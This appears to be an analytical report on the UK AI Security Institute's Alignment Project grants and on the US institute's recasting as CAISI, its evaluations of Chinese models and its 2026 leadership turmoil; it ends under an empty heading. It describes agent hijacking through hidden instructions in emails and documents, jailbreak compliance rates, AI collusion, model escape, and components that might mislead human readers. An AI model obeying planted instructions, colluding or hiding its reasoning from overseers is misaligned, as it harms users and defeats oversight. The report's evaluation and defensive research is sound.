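The case for cognitive science is that AI training depends on human judgment. Developers train most chatbots on people's ratings, and people make mistakes when they judge answers that are long, technical or flattering. Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University who advises the fund, argues on the UK AI Security Institute's website that knowledge of human intelligence can guide the development of aligned AI and help people anticipate how AI will change human thinking.

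The agenda also reflects the institute's own interests. The institute acknowledged that many of the questions concerned debate and similar methods because its own researchers and their collaborators had worked on them. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, co-invented debate. The institute promised to develop the other areas in later versions and accepted ideas from outside the list, but an applicant who wanted to show that debate would not work would have been applying to people who had worked on it for years.

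Theoretical work is also hard for a company to stop, because an economist can develop a model on paper without access to an unreleased chatbot. OpenAI similarly argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that AI developers are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and huge amounts of computing power, but have no lasting advantage in many other kinds. It adds that outside research would matter most if today's dominant methods stopped working as AI advances.

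### Five of the funded projects

The best-known recipient is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Language models ordinarily learn from web pages that mix facts, opinions and lies. LawZero wants its system to record where each claim came from and how trustworthy the source is, so that it learns that somebody made the claim without necessarily treating it as true.

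Scientist AI also has two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue aims, as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone. An obvious difficulty is that readable messages only help if they reflect what actually led to the answer. Two components trained together might learn to use ordinary words in ways that a human reader would misunderstand.

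Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. With colleagues, they are modelling how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time and the trade-offs between usefulness and safety that result. They will also study "memory design", the choice of what an AI system remembers. Forgetting past interactions might make it harder for AI systems to collude with each other, but it might also make them less useful to returning customers. The institute's agenda had cited earlier work by Bergemann and Morris as a starting point. The agenda may have attracted the researchers it was written for, or the institute may already have had a good idea of whom it wanted to fund.

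At Stanford, the physicist Eva Silverstein and the neuroscientist Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca earlier developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent. An ordinary optimiser behaves roughly like a ball that rolls downhill and slows to a stop in a valley. Energy Conserving Descent treats training as motion without friction, and its designers can calculate in advance how likely it is to end up in different places.

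The team will test the method at a larger scale and try a change to the part of a language model that determines which earlier words are relevant. A harder question is whether predictable training would also let developers control the result, for instance by steering a model towards a complicated solution that is aligned and away from a simpler one that is not. Developers might be able to predict how likely each outcome is without being able to make good outcomes common.

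Two other projects involve Stanford's department of management science and engineering (MS&E). The department's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned and catastrophically dangerous system. Much of the argument about this danger relies on informal reasoning and isolated experiments. With a precise model, researchers would have to state their assumptions, and critics could then reject particular ones.

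The statistician John Duchi leads the other Stanford project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari. They are studying what data a developer needs for an AI agent to reflect people's honest preferences. The institute's own companionship trial illustrates the problem, because people's first ratings of warm chatbots poorly predicted how they felt a month later.

In February 2026, the institute announced the projects by their aims, so it is too early to judge their value from that announcement. It recommended that projects generally last 6 to 24 months, but only 4 to 6 months if the institute itself paid for them. Some grants could therefore have ended by autumn 2026, while others will probably run into 2028.

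### The second round that did not open

When ministers announced the awards, they said a second round would open in summer 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute repeated this on the fund's website in March. By mid-August the institute had replaced the notice, and *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

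It gave no reason. The government had begun to dissolve the institute's parent department in July, and such a reorganisation can easily delay a grant programme, but the timing alone does not establish the cause.

Funding may better explain what happened to the second round. In February the government described £27 million as "available" and promised another round. According to the later notice, the fund awarded over £27 million in its first round. OpenAI also wrote that its contribution would fund more projects in the round then under way. If the first round used all the money, a second would have needed new pledges from ministers, companies or philanthropies.

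Researchers who had been preparing a proposal since February had at most a few months' warning. A university department can hardly hire people or plan a doctoral programme around a fund that may not return, and the institute had hoped to attract specialists who would move into alignment for the long term.

### How much comes from companies

The fund has 16 named backers:

| Type of backer | Names | Amounts announced separately |
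|---|---|---|
| Governments and public bodies | UK AI Security Institute, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Australian AI safety institute, UK Research and Innovation, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | None |
| Companies | OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Anthropic | £5.6 million from OpenAI; up to £5 million in credits from AWS |
| Philanthropies, research organisations and private investors | CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures | None |

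OpenAI provided about 21% of the £27 million and almost half of the £12 million that arrived in February. At the average grant of £450,000, its contribution would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects.

The full company share is harder to calculate because it is unclear whether the £27 million total includes all the AWS credits. If it does, OpenAI and AWS account for £10.6 million, or 39%. If the credits are additional, the two companies provide £10.6 million of £32 million, or 33%. Neither figure includes Microsoft or Anthropic. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic was contributing computing resources, but the government's announcements did not state their value. Companies therefore provide at least a fifth of the fund's support and quite possibly more than a third.

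Computing credits worth £5 million at list price can cost a cloud company less than a £5 million cash grant, and researchers who build their experiments on its service may later become paying customers. The credits are still valuable to a university team that could not otherwise afford to train or test large models.

### Who chooses the projects and who owns the results

The institute runs the selection process, and some of its rules protect that process. Research sponsors cannot sit on the final panel, because they might favour proposals they helped to write, and they cannot tell applicants the outcome. OpenAI states that its money neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one. The timing partly supports this, since experts had already reviewed the proposals when OpenAI announced its grant.

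Other rules leave more room for influence. Each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria, and the guidance makes no exception for companies. It is unclear whether any company has done so. OpenAI's statement covers only OpenAI's part in this round.

The published rules for applicants state that the institute will consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but they do not define a conflict or explain what happens when somebody has one. This matters because the field is small. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, and LawZero received a grant. Zico Kolter, another adviser, is on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The advisers guide the fund's "direction and research focus", while the selection board makes the awards, so Bengio may have had nothing to do with LawZero's grant, but an outsider cannot confirm that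 from the rules. The institute could settle the matter by publishing a short list of who stepped aside from which decision.

Grant recipients own the intellectual property they produce but give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence to use it, which the Project can extend to others. The rules do not specify whether the companies in the coalition could receive such a licence. If they could, OpenAI might gain the use of results from projects that cost almost five times the £5.6 million it contributed. Alignment research does the most good if the companies that build the most capable systems adopt it, which makes such an arrangement less objectionable. But the public could fairly complain if one company obtained a method that its smaller rivals had to pay for.

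The right to publish is less certain than ownership. The institute told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the type of project and the source of the money, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Projects backed by venture capital may have commercial secrets to protect. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that the agreement for institute-funded projects is standard and non-negotiable, but that other funders may set their own terms.

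### Industry influence and the case for making companies pay

With this fund, the sponsors' influence on which questions get studied is probably a bigger danger than the suppression of unwelcome results, which is what critics of company money usually worry about. AI companies want alignment to succeed because customers will not trust systems that misbehave, and the British government wants it for much the same reason. At the launch, it described lack of trust as one of the largest barriers to the adoption of AI. Research that makes models more reliable therefore suits all the funders. Some of them would be less keen on a study of whether a particular company's safety claims are true, or whether developers should delay a type of system until alignment is solved. The fund did accept non-technical proposals, but they had to fit its priorities.

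Another risk is that the institute comes to depend on companies for funding. If they provide a third of the money, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them when it sets the topics for the next round. The institute also publishes tests of their models. Even if it never softens a report, outsiders may doubt a favourable result once they learn that the developer is a donor. Companies also gain some credit from a government press release that presents them as partners in safety.

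There is still a strong case for taking the companies' money, because they expect to profit from the technology and taxpayers would otherwise have to pay for research on its risks or do without some of it. If OpenAI had spent its £5.6 million on its own grant scheme, it would have chosen the topics, judges and winners. It gave up most of that control by putting the money into a common fund. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said at the time that the hardest problems needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

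Private money may also give researchers more time. The institute advised that projects it funded directly should last four to six months, probably because government departments have to spend their budgets within a financial year. Applicants complained that they could not recruit a researcher and finish the work in that time. A philanthropy or a company can commit money for two years without Treasury approval.

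On balance, the arrangement seems better than leaving companies to fund outside research, but the safeguards are weaker than they need to be. The institute could keep donors out of the scoring, bar them from restricting publication and disclose how much each has given. None of this would require new money. The fund would be better protected if companies could not withdraw their contributions, but voluntary gifts cannot provide that protection for long.

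### How large the fund is

The Alignment Project's £27 million is a large sum for a field as small as alignment research. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, paid for about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight in 2024. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, £27 million is about $36 million, or three times as much. But the fund's projects can last two years, while the Open Philanthropy figure covers one. Spread over two years, the fund would provide $18 million a year, one and a half times Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on this work. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder.

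The Alignment Project began with £15 million, about a quarter of the budget of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious and risky research. Its present total is a little under half of Safeguarded AI's. Safeguarded AI concentrates on mathematical assurances for AI systems, while the Alignment Project funds 60 teams in many disciplines. ARIA also backs the Alignment Project, and its technical specialist Nora Ammann said the two programmes would complement each other. If any of the 60 small projects produces a promising method, ARIA might be able to develop it on a larger scale.

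The £27 million total is also large for the institute, equal to about 40% of the £66 million it reports as its annual funding, although much of the money comes from other funders. It probably accounts for most of the £34 million in research funding that the institute said it had enabled in 2025.

### Whether the institute should fund research at all

In a November 2026 article, Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned against the institute becoming a research funder. They argued that it should keep its technical staff, its most important asset, for work where it adds something unique. The warning was only two sentences long, and the article did not discuss the Alignment Project, but the fund's rules suggest how the argument would apply to it.

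Grants take up a great deal of the specialists' time. Sponsors read more than 800 initial proposals and worked with 101 teams for three to four weeks each. If a sponsor spent one day a week on each team for four weeks, that stage alone would have taken about 400 working days, or almost two years of one person's time. Monthly calls with 60 projects would add 720 calls a year. Many organisations can run a grant competition, but few people in government outside the institute can test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities.

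Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that the institute keep some role in outside research by working with ARIA on a few "big bets", such as ways to verify what AI developers are doing and to trace the actions of AI agents. The institute would help set the priorities and lend its experts, which would let it influence research without running a grant programme itself.

OpenAI had made the opposite case in February when it explained why it gave its money to the institute, citing the institute's partners in government, universities, philanthropy and industry, its experience with grants, and a large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. OpenAI has an interest in good relations with the institute, which is a reason to discount its praise somewhat, but most of these advantages are real, and a new funder would have had to build them from nothing.

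The institute's knowledge is a better reply than its administrative experience. People who test models every week know which safety methods fail in practice and can tell a mathematician which assumption is unrealistic. They can also learn from the researchers they fund. The institute is unlikely to hire Bergemann or Silverstein as a civil servant, but a grant gives its staff a reason to talk to them every month. The institute can also keep funding this work if companies become less willing to share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry they might.

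Their objection therefore applies more strongly to administering the grants than to the research. Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council staff helped to run the Systemic AI Safety Grants, and a similar division of labour would free the institute's specialists to write the research questions and advise the teams. It would also help protect independence, because a research council could handle the companies' money and the conflicts of interest while the institute kept testing the companies' models.

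## How the US institute was recast as CAISI in 2025

The US Commerce Department renamed its AI safety institute CAISI in June 2025, less than four months after the UK institute changed its name. The US institute had published little until shortly before it was renamed, so the comparison of its old and new work is based on a few documents from 2024 and a longer series from September 2025 onwards.

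### What the institute produced before 2025

On 29 August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements with AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure and reduce risks. Such a memorandum is normally not legally binding, so the institute depended on the companies' continued goodwill.

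The first result, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, came out in November. The two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of the model's biological, cyber and software abilities and of its safeguards, and gave Anthropic their findings before the release on 22 October. For biology, they published only the American results, as MLex noted in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, thought the findings on biology and safeguards revealed significant shortcomings and showed why the institute was needed, as it wrote in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*.

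In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a longer technical report on OpenAI's o1. It covered biology, hacking, and the model's ability to write software and help develop AI. The ability to help develop AI matters because a model that can do AI research might speed up the development of its successors.

That autumn the two institutes and Singapore's also tested the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 on three public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The purpose was to learn how institutes could run a test together rather than to produce new findings about Llama. One benchmark covered fourteen languages, and NIST acknowledged that leading models had probably already mastered the other two.

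In July 2024 the institute also published draft guidance on how developers could stop people from misusing their models, for example to build weapons or attack computer systems. It revised the draft in January 2025.

None of this work was designed to measure discrimination. As in Britain, fairness was more prominent in the government's plans for AI than in the institute's published tests.

### From a revoked order to a new name

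President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 and asked for a new AI plan within 180 days, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. The revocation removed the presidential instructions that the institute had been set up to support. The institute could stay open because the Commerce Department had placed it within NIST, and the agreements with the two companies did not depend on the order.

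The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. The American press reported that month that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to 500 recently hired employees, including some at the institute. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff left as a result. NIST remained unstable into the summer. Slides it showed its advisory committee on 10 June list an acting director, an acting chief financial officer and an acting chief counsel (NIST, 2025).

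In March, Wired reported that NIST had changed the terms for members of the institute's research consortium. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It had previously encouraged work on detecting models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth. These terms applied to outside researchers, so the government had begun to redirect their work three months before it announced a new mandate for the institute.

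Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that mandate on 3 June 2025 and renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. This is a strange description of the institute, which had no power to censor or regulate anyone and issued only voluntary guidance.

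MeriTalk, a government technology news site, took Lutnick's statement to mean that the department would keep its concern for safety but also emphasise innovation. Carvao (2025) saw a larger change, arguing in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School that the government had moved from a vision of long-term risk reduction and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

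### The old and new mandates

The table sets the 2024 description of the institute, together with its founding announcement, against the June 2025 statement.

| Subject | Before 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | To help industry harness and secure commercial AI |
| Risks to test | "A range of risk areas" | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons |
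| Standards and guidance | Testing, safety, security and ways to identify AI-made content | Security of AI systems, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Companies | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; industry's main point of contact in government |
| Foreign AI | No separate task | Abilities and adoption of foreign systems, hidden backdoors, foreign influence and the state of international competition |
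| Other governments | Joint work with the UK institute and others | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and support for US dominance of AI standards |

The change in the second row is smaller than it looks. The institute had already concentrated on biology and hacking, and the words "such as" leave room for other risks. But "demonstrable" could exclude research on dangers nobody has yet observed, such as a model escaping human control. Researchers often cannot tell whether a risk is demonstrable until they test for it, so the criterion is easiest to apply to subjects the institute already understands. The 2024 tests of whether o1 could help develop AI would be harder to justify under this wording than tests of hacking.

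The new mandate also covers "unclassified" evaluations. In principle, this lets CAISI publish more of its work than an institute that relies on secret material could, but the mandate does not require it to. CAISI was to develop methods and run tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

The last row is the most awkward for a research body. If CAISI found an American model dangerous, a foreign government could cite the finding to argue for regulating it, and CAISI's mandate is to resist such regulation when it is burdensome and unnecessary. The old institute was also supposed to support innovation, but its mandate did not include arguing against other countries' laws.

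The section on foreign AI gave CAISI a subject the government wanted it to publish on. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to research and publish evaluations of the leading Chinese models.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that makes open-weight models. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, approached the performance of leading American products, apparently at a much lower cost. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government assessment of DeepSeek against the leading American models.

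The researchers tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, while CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

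- The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- When asked openly malicious questions with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them. The American models complied with 8%.
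- Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions from a third party.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. This test used 190 questions, according to iHLS, a security news site.
- Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

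Such figures are easy to misreport. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* said that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more, but the second result was that the American model cost 35% less. If the American model costs 65 cents for work that costs a dollar with DeepSeek, DeepSeek costs about 54% more.

In December, CAISI republished some of the same scores in its evaluation of another Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The scores, which are percentages of tasks solved, show how much the result depends on the choice of American model.

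| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

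GPT-5 was far better than DeepSeek at hacking but only moderately better at repairing software. The only American open-weight model in the table is gpt-oss, which scored lower than DeepSeek's V3.1 on six of the eight benchmarks that CAISI reported in December, including three of the five here. A business that wanted to run a model on its own computers could therefore have taken the same data as a reason to choose DeepSeek, at least for work outside cyber security.

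CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That is fair for Cybench, where the two models tied, but less fair for CVE-Bench, where Kimi scored almost 14 points higher, and for the mathematics benchmark, where it beat all the American models in the comparison. The description is not false, but a writer with no interest in the competition between the United States and China might not have called the improvement modest.

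In the political test, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, a rate similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It agreed with 7% in English and with fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since September and warned readers not to compare the new scores directly with the old.

### The case against the DeepSeek report

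Secretary Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025), the report itself called Chinese models "adversary AI". But CAISI stated in a disclaimer quoted by MeriTalk that it did not assert the superiority of any model "on any specific task or in general". It also called the results preliminary and admitted that its measurements had methodological limitations. Lutnick's summary is hard to reconcile with these caveats.

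Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored AI models, wrote the angriest criticism, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, which called CAISI's report a "political hit piece disguised as science". His main complaint was that the report did not clearly distinguish between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and downloading the model to run on one's own computer, which does not. CAISI counted such downloads as part of a national security problem. Hartford also pointed out that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware.

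He is right about where the data goes, but the security tests are still relevant. An agent on a company's own server can still read an email that contains hidden instructions and obey them. The jailbreaking result matters more to a business that puts the model in a product and does not want customers to misuse it than to a criminal, who can remove a downloaded model's refusals anyway.

Hartford also objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. This is partly wrong, since the study included gpt-oss, though not Meta's Llama or models from the French company Mistral. All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed agreements in 2024. MeriTalk observed that the study left out xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might have worsened the average American result on misleading statements.

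His strongest point about political bias is that CAISI checked whether models repeated the Chinese government's claims, but not whether American models repeated the American government's. The test was still useful, because Chinese law requires developers to censor their models and foreign users may not notice, but it could find only Chinese propaganda. CAISI's mandate covers foreign influence but not domestic influence, so a politician's decision about what to investigate limited what the researchers could find.

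CAISI's private benchmarks are easier to defend than Hartford suggests. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, as it does for the UK institute's unpublished tasks. Hartford called the benchmarks "advocacy research" because outsiders cannot repeat them, which is a real drawback. CAISI can best address it by publishing how it builds the tests and letting another trusted body check them.

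Supporters found the report useful for policy. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that it confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models, which he compared to "Huawei on steroids". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped it would help pass a ban on using DeepSeek on government devices.

Some academics also relied on CAISI's data. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford issue brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), used CAISI's count of models that other developers had built from Chinese ones. It also cited CAISI's finding that many leading models perform differently in independent tests than in their developers' own. The brief applied the "12 times" figure to jailbreaking, although NIST gave it for agent hijacking. The mistake matters little because the jailbreaking rates, 94% and 8%, also differ by a factor of nearly 12. The academics' use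 of the data is a better sign of its quality than praise from a congressman who already wanted a ban.

### How CAISI measures a lag

In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that put the model about eight months behind the best American ones. To produce a single number from many benchmarks, CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, and task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is:

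*pᵢⱼ* = *σ*(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

A model has a one-half probability of success when its ability (*θ*) equals the task's difficulty (*δ*), and the probability rises as its ability increases relative to the difficulty. CAISI finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

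DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance. CAISI estimates a model's lag by finding when the best American models reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 roughly matched GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI (2026) attributed the difference to the choice of benchmarks. On public mathematics problems, V4 scored 96% or 97%, close to the American models. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating software into another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. It also did much worse on an abstract reasoning test whose questions are not public.

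CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly. Both are good reasons to trust CAISI's comparison more than DeepSeek's own. However, the eight-month figure comes from one reasonable way of combining scores. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, but only one of the nine benchmarks it reported tested abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest subjects. That benchmark seems to have counted as much as three mathematics benchmarks combined.

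The UK institute has provided a partial check on CAISI's measurements. In the July 2026 study described earlier, it found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published the same month, reached the same conclusion about hacking and rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was about six months old. The institutes share software and some methods, so their results are not fully independent. But the British government has less to gain from an American lead, so its institute's agreement with CAISI makes it less likely that CAISI skewed its measurements to please the White House.

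CAISI also published results that favoured the Chinese company. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI compared the full cost of tasks that both models had solved, because DeepSeek's published price was more than twice as high for input text but lower for output text. In September 2025 it had found the American model cheaper, and Lutnick had emphasised that result. The reversal suggests that the cost comparison could favour either country's models.

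Politicians do not always use the results so carefully. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 while praising work that would let businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". That evaluation measured ability and cost, and its most practical finding for a business was that the model was good value.

### Testing agents and hackers

CAISI's work on AI agents is the clearest example of technical research that began before the institute was renamed and continued afterward. In a hijacking attack, somebody hides an instruction in an email, calendar or document that an agent reads for its user, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. In January 2025 the institute's staff showed that standard tests understated the danger. Their new attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest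 attack in the existing test.

In the DeepSeek evaluation, hijacked agents sent simulated phishing emails, ran simulated malware and passed on simulated users' login details. By July 2026 CAISI had developed a larger private benchmark called HijackEval. It tests each model against 31 publicly known attacks, which are hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and records how often the agent carries out one of four malicious tasks. A separate system then searches automatically for attacks tailored to the model, because a real attacker would not use only publicly known ones.

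None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It resisted tailored attacks better than the other open-weight models but less well than the American closed models. CAISI plainly reported this considerable change from its first DeepSeek report. The tailored test used only one malicious task and one place to hide it, so CAISI was right to call the model only "potentially" more robust.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks in which an agent had to develop a working attack on software, apparently because nothing in the request was openly malicious. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones.

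Two weeks later, CAISI and the UK institute published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. One part used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 could not use any of them to take full control of the target program, while the best models did so for 20 on average. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps on The Last Ones, the British institute's simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once given access.

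Such a finding is useful to anyone who defends a network, whatever their view of competition with China. CAISI has also taken on less adversarial work on agents. One initiative that NIST lists among CAISI's activities aims to ensure that an agent can act "securely on behalf of its users" and work with other agents.

### Continuity or a narrower institute

The case for continuity is based on the technical work. CAISI stayed within NIST, kept the two company agreements and went on testing with the UK institute. Anthropic reports that both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 in August. The work therefore continued through the change of name. CAISI's testers also found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that summer, which is further evidence that they could still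 do difficult research on American products.

The mandate and the terms for outside researchers better support the view that the institute's work narrowed. The June 2025 statement does not mention fairness, civil rights, privacy or the identification of AI-made content. In July, the AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its widely used voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A university group that had joined the consortium to study discrimination lost a government partner for that work, although the institute's own staff had published no such study.

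The revocation of Biden's order in January affected civil rights more than the institute's new name did. The order had given several federal agencies duties on discrimination, which restoring "safety" to the institute's name would not bring back. The institute was never the main agency with those duties.

The institute's own research also narrowed, though less obviously. In 2024 it issued public reports under its name on unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2025 the public learned about CAISI's work on Anthropic's filters and ChatGPT Agent from the companies, which chose what to describe and when. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM gave scores and listed specific weaknesses, and the Chinese developers had no say in them. CAISI might lose access to an American company's unreleased models if it published an unflattering result, but it can test open-weight models without anyone's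 permission.

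## The US institute in 2026: changes of director, a halt to publication and closer ties to the White House

In 2025 the main limit on CAISI's work on American models was the companies' willingness to cooperate. In 2026, according to several press reports, the White House imposed its own limits by removing a director after four days and telling the institute to stop publishing its evaluations.

### Burns, Fall and Raman

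Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, but accounts of his departure differ slightly. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a director hired and fired within days. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article in full, says the White House abruptly asked him to resign.

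MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, said the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The Journal reported that some officials thought the move stemmed from the administration's feud with the company. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed it "in part" to hostility towards Anthropic.

None of these reports mentions a general rule against letting somebody who recently left a developer oversee tests of its products, though there is a reasonable argument for one. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July. An Anthropic researcher considering a government job could fairly conclude that the White House objects to Anthropic rather than to industry experience. This shrinks the already small pool of specialists from which CAISI recruits.

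Chris Fall took over about a week after the news of Burns's removal. He had been an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary and, before that, a vice-president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the federal government. He had also run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he had resigned after three months.

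It is unclear whether Fall left by choice. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official as saying that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, says on one page that Fall resigned and on the next that the White House "ousted" him. The evidence that he was ousted is thin. Of the two articles about CAISI that Khanna cites for it, the Journal's appeared six weeks before the resignation, and Transformer's refers to Fall as CAISI's head.

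Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had already spent several weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post when the news broke. This supports the department's account that Fall was a temporary director, but it does not rule out pressure on Fall to leave sooner than planned.

Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST, a much larger agency, which left little time to argue with the White House over a single report. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but on 8 November, almost 16 weeks later, the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent head.

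### The instruction to stop publishing

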